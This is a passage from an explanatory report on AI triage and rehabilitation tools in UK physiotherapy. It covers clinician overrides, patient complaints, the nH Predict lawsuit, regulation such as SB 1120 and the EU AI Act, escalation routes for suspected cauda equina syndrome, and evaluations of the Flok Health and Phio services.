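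Before overriding the tool, the physiotherapist should check what data it used. A wrong measurement or operation date would explain the disagreement, and the same kind of error might be affecting other patients. Measuring the knee again may provide enough further evidence for this case. A colleague's opinion is worth having if the physiotherapist's plan is unusual, or if the tool has information the physiotherapist lacks, such as three weeks of readings from a wearable sensor.

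The patient's treatment should continue while the disagreement is being resolved. One clinician can usually safely override the tool to give a patient more care than it recommended. If the override removes care, such as by cancelling a referral, a colleague should review it, because there may be no other chance to catch a mistake.

The physiotherapist should tell the man about the disagreement if it could affect his choice. He might be glad to hear that he could stop coming to appointments. He can also ask for the reasons, or for another physiotherapist to examine his knee.

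### Recording an override

A record of the override lets the next clinician see why the plan differs from the tool's. In the man's case, it could look like this, with an invented product and dates:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool's output | Discharge with home exercises; recovery complete at six weeks |
| Tool and version | RehabPlan 3.4, 2 December 2026, 10:05 |
| Findings | Right knee bends to 70°, measured twice. Needs both hands on the rail to climb stairs. No sign of infection or a blood clot. |
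| Decision and reasons | Override. Continue weekly treatment. He lives on the second floor with no lift. The tool recorded a bend of 100°, probably a camera error. |
| Advice to patient | Told him that the software suggested discharge and why I disagree. He wants to continue. He will seek same-day help for a hot or leaking wound, fever or a swollen, painful calf, and call 999 for chest pain or breathlessness. |
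| Follow-up | Told the surgical team about the stiffness today. Remeasure on 9 December. Reported the wrong measurement to the clinical safety officer. |

Recording every override could discourage physiotherapists from making them. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes three minutes of typing, a physiotherapist with 15 minutes for 40 ratings loses a fifth of that time with a single override. The record also makes physiotherapists who disagree easier to identify than colleagues who approve everything, and a manager could use it to rank staff by how often they override.

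There seems to be no study of whether this happens among physiotherapists, but the objection is plausible and providers should plan for it. The software can fill in its output, its version and the time, so the physiotherapist only has to write two or three sentences. A full record makes sense when an override changes how urgently someone is seen, stops care or dismisses a warning. If the override only changes which shoulder exercises the patient does, the ordinary clinical note is enough. In an emergency, the physiotherapist should send the patient for urgent care first and write the record afterwards.

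Providers should also ask for a reason when a physiotherapist accepts a high-risk recommendation, such as keeping someone with leg pain at home, so that staff have no incentive to agree just to avoid giving one. Managers shouldn't set targets for override rates, because these are a poor measure of how well staff review recommendations. Keeping no records would be worse, because the provider couldn't tell which overrides helped patients, and the physiotherapist would have little to show the HCPC or a court.

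### The tool raises a danger that the physiotherapist doubts

Suppose a tool flags possible cauda equina syndrome because a man with back pain has ticked "trouble passing urine". The physiotherapist suspects a false alarm because the man's notes show he has had an enlarged prostate for years.

The physiotherapist is probably right, but the man is reporting bladder trouble today and the notes only describe what it was like last year, so nobody should cancel the warning from the notes alone. The physiotherapist should phone him and ask whether anything has changed, and whether he has any numbness or weakness. If the bladder problem is exactly as it was last year and he has no other worrying symptoms, the physiotherapist can lower the rating, record why and tell him which symptoms should make him seek emergency help. If it has changed, or if he doesn't answer the phone, the warning stands and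 the physiotherapist should follow the service's urgent procedure.

If the call leaves the physiotherapist unsure, a second clinician can help, but only if one is available straight away. Waiting until tomorrow for a colleague's view means deciding that the man can wait that long. The physiotherapist should also tell him plainly that he can go to an emergency department himself, whatever the tool recommends or the physiotherapist thinks.

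Some tools give a warning without a reason. The physiotherapist then has no specific concern to rule out, so they should go through all the red-flag questions. If the same false alarm keeps appearing, staff should report it to the manufacturer. Otherwise, they will learn to ignore the tool, even when its warnings are correct.

### The patient contests the decision

An AI tool recommends self-management for a woman with shoulder pain, and a physiotherapist confirms the recommendation. But she has already done exercises for two months and wants an appointment. She may well know something relevant that the form didn't cover.

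If a patient disagrees with the first rating, a physiotherapist who did not approve it should talk to her, preferably after reading her account and before seeing the tool's recommendation. Examining her would be more useful than rereading the same form. Patients in the UK can refuse treatment, but the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Burke* (2005) that they can't insist on treatment a clinician considers unsuitable, so the new reviewer decides what to offer. NHS patients have no legal right to a second opinion, although clinicians rarely refuse to arrange one.

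The patient should keep any existing appointment and her place in the queue during the review. Otherwise, asking for a review could delay her care by weeks. If her symptoms get worse, someone needs to reassess her then rather than wait for the review. If software alone made the decision, she also has the statutory rights described earlier to contest it.

If the conversation doesn't settle the matter, the patient can make a formal complaint. In England, this goes to the provider or to the integrated care board, the local NHS body that pays for the service. She normally has 12 months to complain and should get an acknowledgement within three working days. She should ask for her form, the rating and what the reviewer saw. The provider should save the logs and note the tool's version as soon as the complaint arrives.

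If she is not satisfied with the final response, she can take the complaint to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman for free, normally within a year of learning about the problem. The ombudsman can examine both clinical decisions and poor administration, and can recommend an apology, a payment or changes to the service. These recommendations are not legally binding. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own ombudsmen.

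Different bodies deal with different parts of the same dispute:

| What the patient wants | Where to go |
|---|---|
| A new clinical decision soon | The service's review route, or her GP |
| An investigation, explanation and apology | The provider or integrated care board |
| An independent view of how the NHS handled her case | The ombudsman |
| Action on a physiotherapist's fitness to practise | HCPC |
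| Enforcement of her data protection rights | The Information Commissioner's Office |
| Compensation for an injury | A solicitor, and if necessary the courts, usually within three years |

Complaints can take months, so they are a poor way to get an appointment. The health ombudsman does not cover care that patients pay for themselves, so private patients have to rely on the clinic's own procedure and any independent adjudication scheme it has joined.

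### An employer or insurer enforces the output

The manager might tell the physiotherapist to discharge the man with the stiff knee because the tool has classified his recovery as complete. Employers can decide how much treatment they will fund, but they can't make a physiotherapist certify that a patient has recovered when the examination shows otherwise.

A trust that limits everyone to six sessions has made a decision about resources. It should say so, and a named person should take responsibility for the decision. The physiotherapist should record that the man still needs treatment, tell him that it is stopping because of the service's limit, and help him find care elsewhere. He may never look for other care if he accepts a letter saying that he has recovered.

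A senior physiotherapist who doesn't manage the budget could give a second opinion, and the man's treatment should continue until that person has assessed him. If the instruction is unsafe, the physiotherapist should refuse to sign the discharge and report the concern. Union representatives and the NHS's Freedom to Speak Up guardians can help, and whistleblowing law gives workers some protection against retaliation. The man can complain in the same way as the woman with shoulder pain.

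With private insurance, the physiotherapist recommends treatment and the insurer decides whether to pay for it. The physiotherapist can send the insurer measurements, such as the 70-degree bend, and explain what more treatment should achieve. In the UK, a patient can complain to the insurer and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose final decision binds the insurer if the patient accepts it. The patient may have to pay for treatment in the meantime and may not get the money back.

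### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known legal dispute of this kind is the US case *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*. It concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance for older and some disabled people. Members of UnitedHealth's plans, and the estates of members who had died, allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut short members' rehabilitation. The algorithm estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar earlier patients.

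Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of Lokken's rehabilitation, and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken had the fractures, that he had physical therapy in early July 2022, that UnitedHealth received appeals on his behalf and that it did not cover his later care. The company denies wrongdoing.

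The court has not yet decided any of the main factual disputes:

| Issue | What the plaintiffs allege | UnitedHealth's reply | What the court has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who denied cover | nH Predict, in place of doctors | Only doctors deny cover, without relying on nH Predict | Left the question for later |
| Pressure on staff | Employees had to follow the tool or risk losing their jobs | Denied | Ordered the company to hand over records on pay and performance |
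| Accuracy | Over 90% of denials fail on appeal, and the company knew | Denied | Made no finding |
| Appeals | The company issued new denials after patients won | Denied | Assumed this was true, only to decide whether the case could continue |

UnitedHealth's fullest account of how its staff use nH Predict is *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (UnitedHealth Group, 2026). The company's subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, including physical therapists and nurses, who can approve cover but cannot deny it. If they are unsure, they refer the case to one of about 122 doctors, who review the patient's own clinical information. The coordinators use nH Predict to plan for discharge and to help choose when to review whether a stay is still necessary, but they make the final choice of date themselves.

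Even on this account, the tool could influence decisions. If a coordinator schedules a review for the algorithm's predicted discharge date, the reviewer may start by asking why the patient is still there. That is a much weaker allegation than software denying care, and nobody has proved it. Potter also cites internal documents, first reported by the news site STAT, that show a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's prediction. If staff had to meet that target, they had little freedom to disagree with the prediction.

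Potter explains that the 90% figure is the share of challenged denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to the complaint. The figure therefore isn't the algorithm's error rate. Across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, patients or their clinicians appealed about 12% of 3.2 million denials and won more than 80% of the time. So at least 9.6% of all denials were overturned, and nobody tested the 88% that weren't appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but many others may have been too ill to try.

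### What the courts have ruled

In *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let the case continue but dismissed five of its seven claims. Medicare patients normally have to finish a four-level appeals process before they can sue. It starts with an independent reviewer called a Quality Improvement Organization and ends with the Medicare Appeals Council. None of the plaintiffs had finished it, but Tunheim waived the requirement because, if the allegations were true, UnitedHealth had made finishing almost impossible and patients had suffered irreparable harm.

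The judge dismissed the five claims because federal Medicare law displaces state rules on the same subject. The two remaining claims are for breach of contract and breach of the related duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made decisions about their care, so the question for trial is whether the company kept that promise. The plaintiffs might win without proving that anyone needed more rehabilitation, or lose even if some of them did need it.

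In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce records about how it developed and used nH Predict, how it rewarded staff and how its AI review board oversaw the tool (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*). Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins did not require the company to hand over the tool's source code. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, UnitedHealth must also identify the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class.

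Elkins also cited an October 2024 US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. UnitedHealth started using both together, so it's unclear from the increase how much the algorithm contributed.

The latest ruling appears to be from 1 September 2026. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would undo a price accepted by a regulator. The defence matters because the plaintiffs argue, in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), that members overpaid for clinician review they did not get. Allowing the defence doesn't mean it will succeed.

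The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify the case as a class action, and required the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Elkins asked both sides in September to propose new dates, so the trial may be later.

### Medicare's rules and California's SB 1120

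The federal regulation that Tunheim quoted requires Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, said in guidance that an algorithm that decides cover from a larger data set instead of this information "would not be compliant", as quoted by the AAMC, which represents American medical schools.

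The National Law Review reports that an insurer may use software to predict how long someone will need rehabilitation, but can't end cover on the prediction alone. Manatt's *CMS Weighs in on the Use of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence* adds that the insurer must reassess the patient first and give a specific, detailed explanation. If the software predicted that the man with the stiff knee would need six weeks, someone would still have to check how he was doing in week six before the insurer could end his cover.

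But an insurer could formally meet these requirements by having a doctor open the notes and agree with the prediction. The guidance does not remove automation bias, and a patient who suspects that nobody properly read the notes still has to appeal while unwell.

California's *SB 1120* (2024) prohibits AI from acting to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional who is competent in the relevant clinical issues can do that, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's circumstances. The law does not ban software from approving care, but the software can't base its output solely on data about groups of patients.

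Insurers already used licensed clinicians for these decisions under existing law, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. SB 1120 added direct limits on the software. Regulators can inspect the software and fine health plans that break the rules.

The law covers managed care under Medi-Cal, California's public insurance for people on low incomes, only if the state gets any federal approval it needs. It probably can't protect Medicare Advantage patients. Tunheim dismissed a claim under other California laws because federal law displaced it, though his ruling does not bind courts in California.

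SB 1120 also sets no minimum time for the clinician's review. In a separate lawsuit described by Potter, patients allege that Cigna's doctors used a system called PxDx to deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna is contesting the case. If the allegation is true, a licensed doctor made each decision but had no time to consider the patient's circumstances.

The California rules on communication may be more useful to a physiotherapist who disagrees with an insurer. A denial sent to the treating clinician must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. If treatment is already under way, the insurer can't stop it until the treating clinician has heard about the decision and agreed a suitable care plan. UK providers and insurers could adopt both practices without a change in the law.

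## How should escalation to a human work?

Escalation means passing a case or a concern to a person with more expertise or authority, within a set time. The Chartered Society of Physiotherapy asks for clear routes of escalation but does not describe one. A direct telephone number helps a patient only if somebody answers it. A form that ends with "contact us if you are worried" is not a clear route, because nobody has to reply by a set time.

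### What the route should contain

A provider can set out the whole escalation route on one page, starting with the trigger, which is the event that sends a case to a person. Two members of staff should be able to agree on whether the trigger has occurred, so it should be specific, such as "new difficulty passing urine", rather than vague, such as "significant clinical concern".

The case then goes to a person named on the rota, which should cover every hour that the service accepts forms. A shared inbox is a bad substitute, because ten people can see the same message and each assume a colleague has dealt with it. The time limit should run from when the patient submits the form. If it runs from when someone opens the form, a patient can wait all weekend without the service missing its target.

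The person who receives the escalation needs the patient's own words, the tool's output and version, the answers to the red-flag questions, and the patient's phone number and current location. An AI summary can save time, but it may omit an important detail, so the original text should appear beside it. The person also needs authority to change the rating, book an appointment or send the patient to hospital without first asking a manager or the manufacturer.

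The case should stay open until someone has spoken to the patient and, if she needs hospital care, a hospital clinician has accepted the referral. Sending an email or text does not prove contact. If nobody responds within the time limit, the software should pass the case to a second named person. In an emergency, the patient also needs an instruction she can follow without waiting to hear from anyone.

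### What should trigger it

No UK body appears to have set time limits for escalation from AI triage. The limits below are suggestions for a physiotherapy service to adapt:

| Trigger | Example | Receiving person | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | New difficulty passing urine | Duty physiotherapist | Emergency advice on screen at once, and a call within 30 minutes |
| Missing data | The patient skips the bladder question | Duty physiotherapist | Two hours |
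| Model uncertainty | The tool gives two ratings to the same form | Physiotherapist who triages forms | Same day |
| Patient request | The patient asks to speak to a person | Receptionist with a list of red-flag questions, then a physiotherapist | Next working day, or at once if the answers suggest a red flag |
| Staff concern about a patient | A caller tells the receptionist that toilet paper feels different | Duty physiotherapist | At once |
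| Staff concern about the tool | Three similar mistakes in a week | Clinical safety officer | Same day |

The software should apply symptom triggers as fixed rules, whatever rating the AI gives. Some tools score each possible category, and a provider can send a form to a person when the top two scores are close. This uncertainty rule is much weaker than a symptom trigger, because a tool can give a wrong answer a very high score. If the tool in the worked example had scored self-management at 95%, an uncertainty rule would not have flagged the form from the woman with back pain.

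A blank answer should never count as "no". Patients may skip a question because they don't understand it, or because they don't want to type about their bowels or sex life. Some will tick a red flag and then abandon the form, and someone should call them if they have already given a phone number.

Patients who ask for a person shouldn't have to explain why. Receptionists and support workers should also be able to escalate a case without a physiotherapist's permission. In its response to the National Commission, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body wanted both patients and professionals to have "easy routes to raise concerns".

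### The route for suspected cauda equina syndrome

For the woman with back pain, providers can use the threshold in the *National Suspected Cauda Equina Syndrome (CES) Pathway* (2023). The pathway comes from Getting It Right First Time (GIRFT), an NHS England programme that tries to reduce unjustified variation in care. The Chartered Society of Physiotherapy endorsed it, and NICE's *Interactive care pathway for cauda equina syndrome* (2025) lists it for use in primary, community and hospital care.

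Under the pathway, a patient with back or leg pain should go immediately to the nearest hospital with emergency MRI if any of these symptoms began within the past two weeks:

- difficulty starting to pass urine, or reduced feeling of its flow
- changed sensation around the genitals or anus
- severe or worsening weakness or numbness in both legs
- loss of the feeling of a full rectum
- sexual dysfunction, such as loss of erection or vaginal sensation.

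Sudden pain down both legs without any of these symptoms is a warning sign that calls for an urgent appointment with a musculoskeletal triage service within two weeks. For the woman in the worked example, the answer about her bladder means she needs to be seen immediately rather than within two weeks, which is another reason to make the question compulsory.

The form also has to record when the symptom started and whether it is getting worse. Conte, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Cauda Equina Syndrome*, summarise the 2025 version of the pathway, which covers new or deteriorating symptoms. They add that some older people with a narrowed spinal canal develop the syndrome gradually, with symptoms that come and go, a pattern the national guidance doesn't cover. A tool that screens out symptoms that began more than two weeks ago could miss these patients.

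Applied to the worked example, the route could look like this:

| Step | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The woman reports new difficulty passing urine, and a fixed rule overrides the AI's rating. |
| Instruction | The screen tells her to go now to a named hospital with emergency MRI, or to call 999 if she can't get there. |
| Receiving person | The duty physiotherapist gets an alert by phone. |
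| Time limit | The physiotherapist calls her within 30 minutes of the form arriving. |
| Information | The hospital gets her symptoms, when they started, how they have changed and the time of the call. She gets a copy to take with her. |
| Authority | The physiotherapist refers her directly, without a manager's approval. |
| Confirmation | A named clinician at the hospital accepts the referral, and the physiotherapist checks later that she arrived. |
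| Fallback | If the physiotherapist doesn't respond, a second clinician calls. If the woman doesn't answer, staff keep trying, text her the same advice and ring her emergency contact. |

The pathway allows an emergency referral after a phone assessment if seeing the patient in person would cause delay. Normal results on a physical examination don't rule out the syndrome in someone with these symptoms, so it isn't safe to delay the referral for an examination the next day. If someone at the hospital advises against an emergency referral, the physiotherapist should record the advice and who gave it.

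The route should state the threshold for referral, because clinicians disagree about it. *Physiotherapist's Management of Suspected Cauda Equina Syndrome in the United Kingdom* surveyed 216 physiotherapists about three invented patients with possible signs of the syndrome. For the first patient, 57.9% thought referral to A&E was warranted, compared with 31.5% for the second and 62.5% for the third. A third of the physiotherapists thought it inappropriate to send the first patient because she had already been to A&E, even though the hospital had discharged her without investigating the syndrome. The survey closed in the month GIRFT published the pathway, so practice may have become more consistent since. Still, a provider should make clear that a trigger for referral applies even if the patient has already been to A&E.

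Escalation should also send the patient to the right hospital. The Royal College of Radiologists' *MRI provision for cauda equina syndrome* (2023) expects every acute imaging service to provide access to MRI at all hours, but allows hospitals that can't scan locally to arrange it elsewhere. Local instructions differ too. Reid's *Cauda equina syndrome*, a Scottish referral guide reviewed in June 2026, lets clinicians choose between the on-call orthopaedic team and the emergency department. An app that covers 11 NHS areas therefore needs a current list of hospitals and contacts for each.

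A scan for suspected cauda equina syndrome should take place within four hours of the hospital requesting it. *Improving the suspected cauda equina syndrome pathway* describes an audit at Medway Hospital, which met this target although its patients waited a median of 5.9 hours from arrival to scan, because the target excludes the time before the request. A triage service that measures waiting time from when a physiotherapist opens the form would also miss earlier delays.

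Most escalated patients will not have the syndrome. GIRFT reports a study at the Northern Care Alliance trust in which 4% of emergency scans found it, both before and after the trust adopted the pathway. At that level of risk, the earlier comparison of harms favours scanning if a missed case is at least 24 times as harmful as an unnecessary scan, which seems reasonable. Staff should expect about 24 negative scans for each positive one, and managers shouldn't treat the negative ones as mistakes by the physiotherapist who escalated the patient.

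### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

EU law will require some AI systems to allow human intervention. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, obliges manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. (The Act calls the manufacturer the "provider" and the clinic the "deployer".)

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The manufacturer must help them stay aware of automation bias. These measures must suit the system's risks and level of autonomy, so Article 14 doesn't require a clinician to approve every decision.

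Of the parts of the route above, Article 14 covers authority best. It sets no time limit for a response, no requirement to confirm contact and no fallback if nobody answers. Article 26 adds that the clinic must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. However, a clinic could give a well-trained physiotherapist a stop button and still leave a form unread all weekend. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly criticises the Act for concentrating on manufacturers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of automation bias.

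Article 14 doesn't apply to these systems yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if someone substantially modifies them later, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 14 is due to apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that falls under the EU's medical device rules, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). This probably includes exercise and movement analysis products that need an independent assessment. The date is uncertain because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to take medical devices out of most of the AI Act, according to Hogan Lovells, another law firm. If the EU adopts the proposal, Article 14 may never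 apply to many physiotherapy tools.

The EU AI Act doesn't bind a clinic in Liverpool, but it covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A British manufacturer that also sells in Dublin may therefore build in the same controls for both countries.

### Flok Health

Escalation matters most when no clinician approves the software's decisions. *Flok Health*, a profile by DigitalHealth.London, a programme that supported the company, describes software that can fully automate triage and treatment decisions. Patients with back pain answer questions in an app that resembles a video call, with footage of a real physiotherapist. If the software accepts them, it prescribes exercises, monitors their symptoms and adjusts the treatment each week. Flok is both the software's manufacturer and a healthcare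 provider registered with the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health services in England.

More than 1,000 NHS staff with back pain tried the service at four organisations between May and December 2023. NHS Lothian published the triage results for its own staff. The software approved 92% of them for immediate treatment and sent 5% to another service, such as their GP or NHS 111. Flok's clinicians assessed the remaining 3% by video or phone. They referred one person for urgent care and cleared the rest for treatment by the app.

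At those rates, 1,000 referrals would produce:

| Outcome | Share | People | Work for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the software | 92% | 920 | None at this stage |
| Redirected by the software | 5% | 50 | Checking that they reached the other service |
| Assessed by a clinician | 3% | 30 | An individual assessment |

If each assessment takes half an hour, the 30 assessments need 15 hours of a clinician's time. Calling the 50 redirected people for five minutes each would add about four hours. The total of about 19 hours is much less than the 33 hours a physiotherapist would need to review every form at two minutes each.

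Covering 30 assessments a month is harder than the total suggests. They average one and a half a day over 20 working days, but if they arrive at random, four or more will come on about one day in 15. The app also works at night and on Sundays, when a clinician may have to be available even if nobody calls. The cost of a safe escalation route therefore depends more on the hours it covers than on the number of assessments.

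The 3% may also be too low for ordinary patients. NHS employees are of working age and probably find it easier than most people to describe symptoms. If a service for older patients had to assess 10%, it would need 50 hours per 1,000 referrals. NHS Lothian did not publish the number of staff behind its percentages. HISES's *Initial Flok Health data revealed from Cambridgeshire Community Services NHS Trust pilot* reports that a separate evaluation with NHS Lothian patients is under way and mentions promising early results, but gives no figures.

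### Cambridgeshire and the 2026 expansion

Flok's first large deployment in England was in Cambridgeshire and Peterborough in early 2025. *AI-powered physiotherapy clinic given thumbs-up by MSK patients* (McMillan, 2025) reports that the app treated 2,500 patients over 12 weeks and that fewer than 2% asked for or needed referral to a face-to-face service. The waiting list for back pain fell by 55%, and waits for all musculoskeletal services fell from 18 weeks to under 10. The trust saved 856 hours of clinicians' time a month.

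These results come from the trust and the company. Neither appears to have published a full evaluation, and the published accounts mention no independent evaluator or control group. The trust was also running "superclinics" and community assessment days at the time, which helped cut overall waits and presumably treated some people with back pain. Moving 2,500 people from a waiting list to an app also shortens the list whether or not they get better.

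The evidence on recovery has the same weakness. McMillan (2026), in *Thousands more people receive faster access to expert support*, reports that patients improved by an average of 6.16 points on a musculoskeletal health questionnaire, where more than five points counts as meaningful. People tend to seek help when their back pain is at its worst, and many would have improved anyway. A trial that randomly assigned patients to the app or to usual care could show how much of the improvement came from the app.

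The trust has since bought more of the service. Cambridgeshire Community Services NHS Trust's *Flok Health AI MSK Clinic* (2025) describes a £100,000 contract under which Flok would "fully manage" eligible patients with low back pain or sciatica until the end of March 2026. The trust's *MSK AI Service* (2026) announced a £2 million award to Flok for three years from April, with two optional one-year extensions. By February, the app had reached 11 NHS areas, where more than 2.4 million people can use it.

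The 2026 notice is for a supplier that can take "full clinical and operational ownership" of the pathway, from referral to discharge. It requires CQC registration, round-the-clock availability and an independently assessed (Class IIa) medical device. It doesn't state how quickly a clinician must respond when the software can't safely decide, though the full contract may. The contract should also specify when a case passes from Flok's clinicians to the trust's, especially as the trust probably remains liable for negligent care.

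Flok plans to expand into other conditions, including women's pelvic health. Its escalation triggers would have to change, because new bladder trouble is a red flag in someone with back pain but an ordinary reason to attend a pelvic health clinic.

### Phio

EQL's Phio uses software for triage but usually leaves treatment to people. The healthcare company Connect Health has offered it as PhysioNow. The Bevan Commission's *PhysioNow® in Wales* reports a pilot in two health boards from August to December 2020. Of 1,029 completed consultations, 66% led to a routine physiotherapy appointment, 20% to an urgent one, 2% to urgent medical care and 12% to self-management.

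Phio therefore sent 86% of patients to a physiotherapist, who could notice something the software had missed. Flok's software kept 92% of the Lothian staff within the app. But a physiotherapist's examination protects Phio's patients only if it happens soon enough. Patients whom Phio rated urgent could speak to a physiotherapist within 48 hours in Connect Health's own services, but waited up to two weeks in Wales, where routine patients waited up to 14 weeks.

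The Welsh figures also support providing cover outside office hours. Thirty-four percent of patients used the tool at those times, and 24% of that group had an urgent outcome. That is roughly 84 people in five months who needed prompt attention when the physiotherapy department was probably closed.

The evaluation reports "99.9% agreement and accuracy" without explaining who checked the ratings or how. If clinicians checked all 1,029, that would mean one disagreement, which could have been about a sore elbow or a missed emergency. Connect Health and EQL helped produce the evaluation, which is now six years old. NHS Borders began using Phio in May 2024 (Digital Health, *AI-powered physio platform to be deployed in the NHS*, 2024), so the tool is still relevant in practice, but the current version may perform quite differently.

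### Why a low escalation rate does not prove safety

A low escalation rate can mean that most patients are well and the tool is good at choosing whom to escalate, or that it is missing dangerous conditions. Suppose two triage tools each process 1,000 patients, including three with cauda equina syndrome, and each escalates 30 patients to a clinician. Both have an escalation rate of 3%, even if one escalates all three emergencies and the other escalates none of them.

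Only follow-up can tell these apart, and it has to include the patients the software did not escalate. In the 2023 pilots, Flok followed up the people it had directed elsewhere and was not aware of any missed red flags. But a missed emergency would most likely be among the 92% the software approved. Some of those people would have reported worsening symptoms at their weekly sessions. Others might have stopped using the app and gone to A&E without telling Flok.

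Even complete follow-up leaves a good deal of uncertainty when the outcome is rare. Suppose Flok had traced all 2,500 Cambridgeshire patients and found no missed emergencies. If each patient has a probability p of being a missed emergency, the chance of seeing none among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper end of the 95% range is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

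Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 2,500 patients, 3/n is 0.0012, so a perfect record would still be compatible with a true rate of about one missed emergency in every 830 patients. If 100,000 people used the service, that would be 120 missed emergencies. The true rate could also be zero, and the data could not distinguish between the two.

The number of emergencies matters more than the number of patients when estimating how often the software misses an emergency. Conte and colleagues cite a figure of 0.27% for cauda equina syndrome among people with back pain, or about seven cases in 2,500. If the software caught all seven, the same method gives an upper limit of 35% for the share of emergencies it misses. People who refer themselves to physiotherapy may have a lower risk. If only two of the 2,500 had the syndrome and the software caught both, the upper limit would be 78%.

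To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses fewer than 5% of these emergencies, a provider would need to see it catch about 59 in a row. If 0.27% of patients have such an emergency, that takes nearly 22,000 patients with complete follow-up. No single physiotherapy service is likely to manage this soon, but 11 NHS areas that pooled their results might. A manufacturer can also test its software on past cases or on invented forms with red flags. These tests are much quicker, but they can't show how real patients will describe their symptoms.

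### What should follow an error

If the tool wrongly rated the woman with back pain as suitable for self-management, other patients with the same symptoms may be at home with the same advice. As soon as she is on her way to hospital, someone should search recent forms for similar answers and call those patients. The search should go back at least to the tool's last update, and further if the cause is unknown. The investigation into the cause can wait until the next morning.

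The woman then needs an honest account. The physiotherapist has a professional duty of candour, and providers registered with the CQC also have a legal one. The legal duty covers incidents that cause at least moderate harm and, for NHS bodies, incidents that could do so. The provider must apologise and explain what happened as soon as reasonably practicable, then follow up in writing. An autonomous service such as Flok can't leave this duty to the referring trust, because Flok is itself a registered provider.

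Staff should report the error in the provider's own incident system. In England, NHS services also record patient safety events in a national database called Learn from Patient Safety Events. Staff should report near misses too, such as a dangerous rating that a physiotherapist corrects before the patient sees it, because the next reviewer may not spot the same mistake.

If the tool is a medical device, staff should also send a Yellow Card report to the MHRA. NHS staff in Scotland report device incidents to a separate national centre. Staff don't need to prove that the software caused the harm. A useful report gives the product's name and version, the time, what the patient entered, what the tool recommended and what happened next. The provider should also tell the manufacturer, and save the form and logs straight away.

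Incident reports cover only the errors that somebody noticed, so the provider also needs to audit cases that never reached a clinician. A random sample is good for finding common mistakes, such as exercises that don't suit people with osteoporosis, but poor for finding rare emergencies. If an auditor checked 300 approved patients and found no missed emergencies, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1% for the rate of missed emergencies, several times the expected rate of cauda equina syndrome.

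The auditor should therefore also read every approved form that mentions the bladder, bowel, numbness or both legs. The most informative check is to compare approved patients with hospital records to see who had an emergency spinal scan or operation in the following weeks. A private company can't do this by itself, so the contract should require the trust to help and should settle the data protection arrangements.

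Someone must also have the authority to suspend the tool. The duty physiotherapist should be able to stop it from rating back-pain forms immediately, at any hour. The clinical safety officer and a senior manager can decide the same day whether to suspend it altogether. Any one of three events should be enough for a suspension: a missed red flag with no known cause, an unannounced update, or finding that the escalation phone has gone unanswered.

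Suspending an AI tool is only realistic if patients can get care another way. If Cambridgeshire switched off an app that saves 856 hours a month, it would need the equivalent of more than five full-time staff to cover the work. A trust without those staff will be tempted to keep using a tool it doubts. Before launch, the trust should decide which patients clinicians would see first, who would do the work and what it would tell the other patients about the delay.

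The manufacturer will usually want the tool back in service quickly, so it shouldn't decide alone when to restart it. The provider's safety officer should test the corrected version on the original form and on other forms that describe the same symptoms in different words. For the first few weeks after the restart, a physiotherapist should read every back-pain form before the patient receives the rating.
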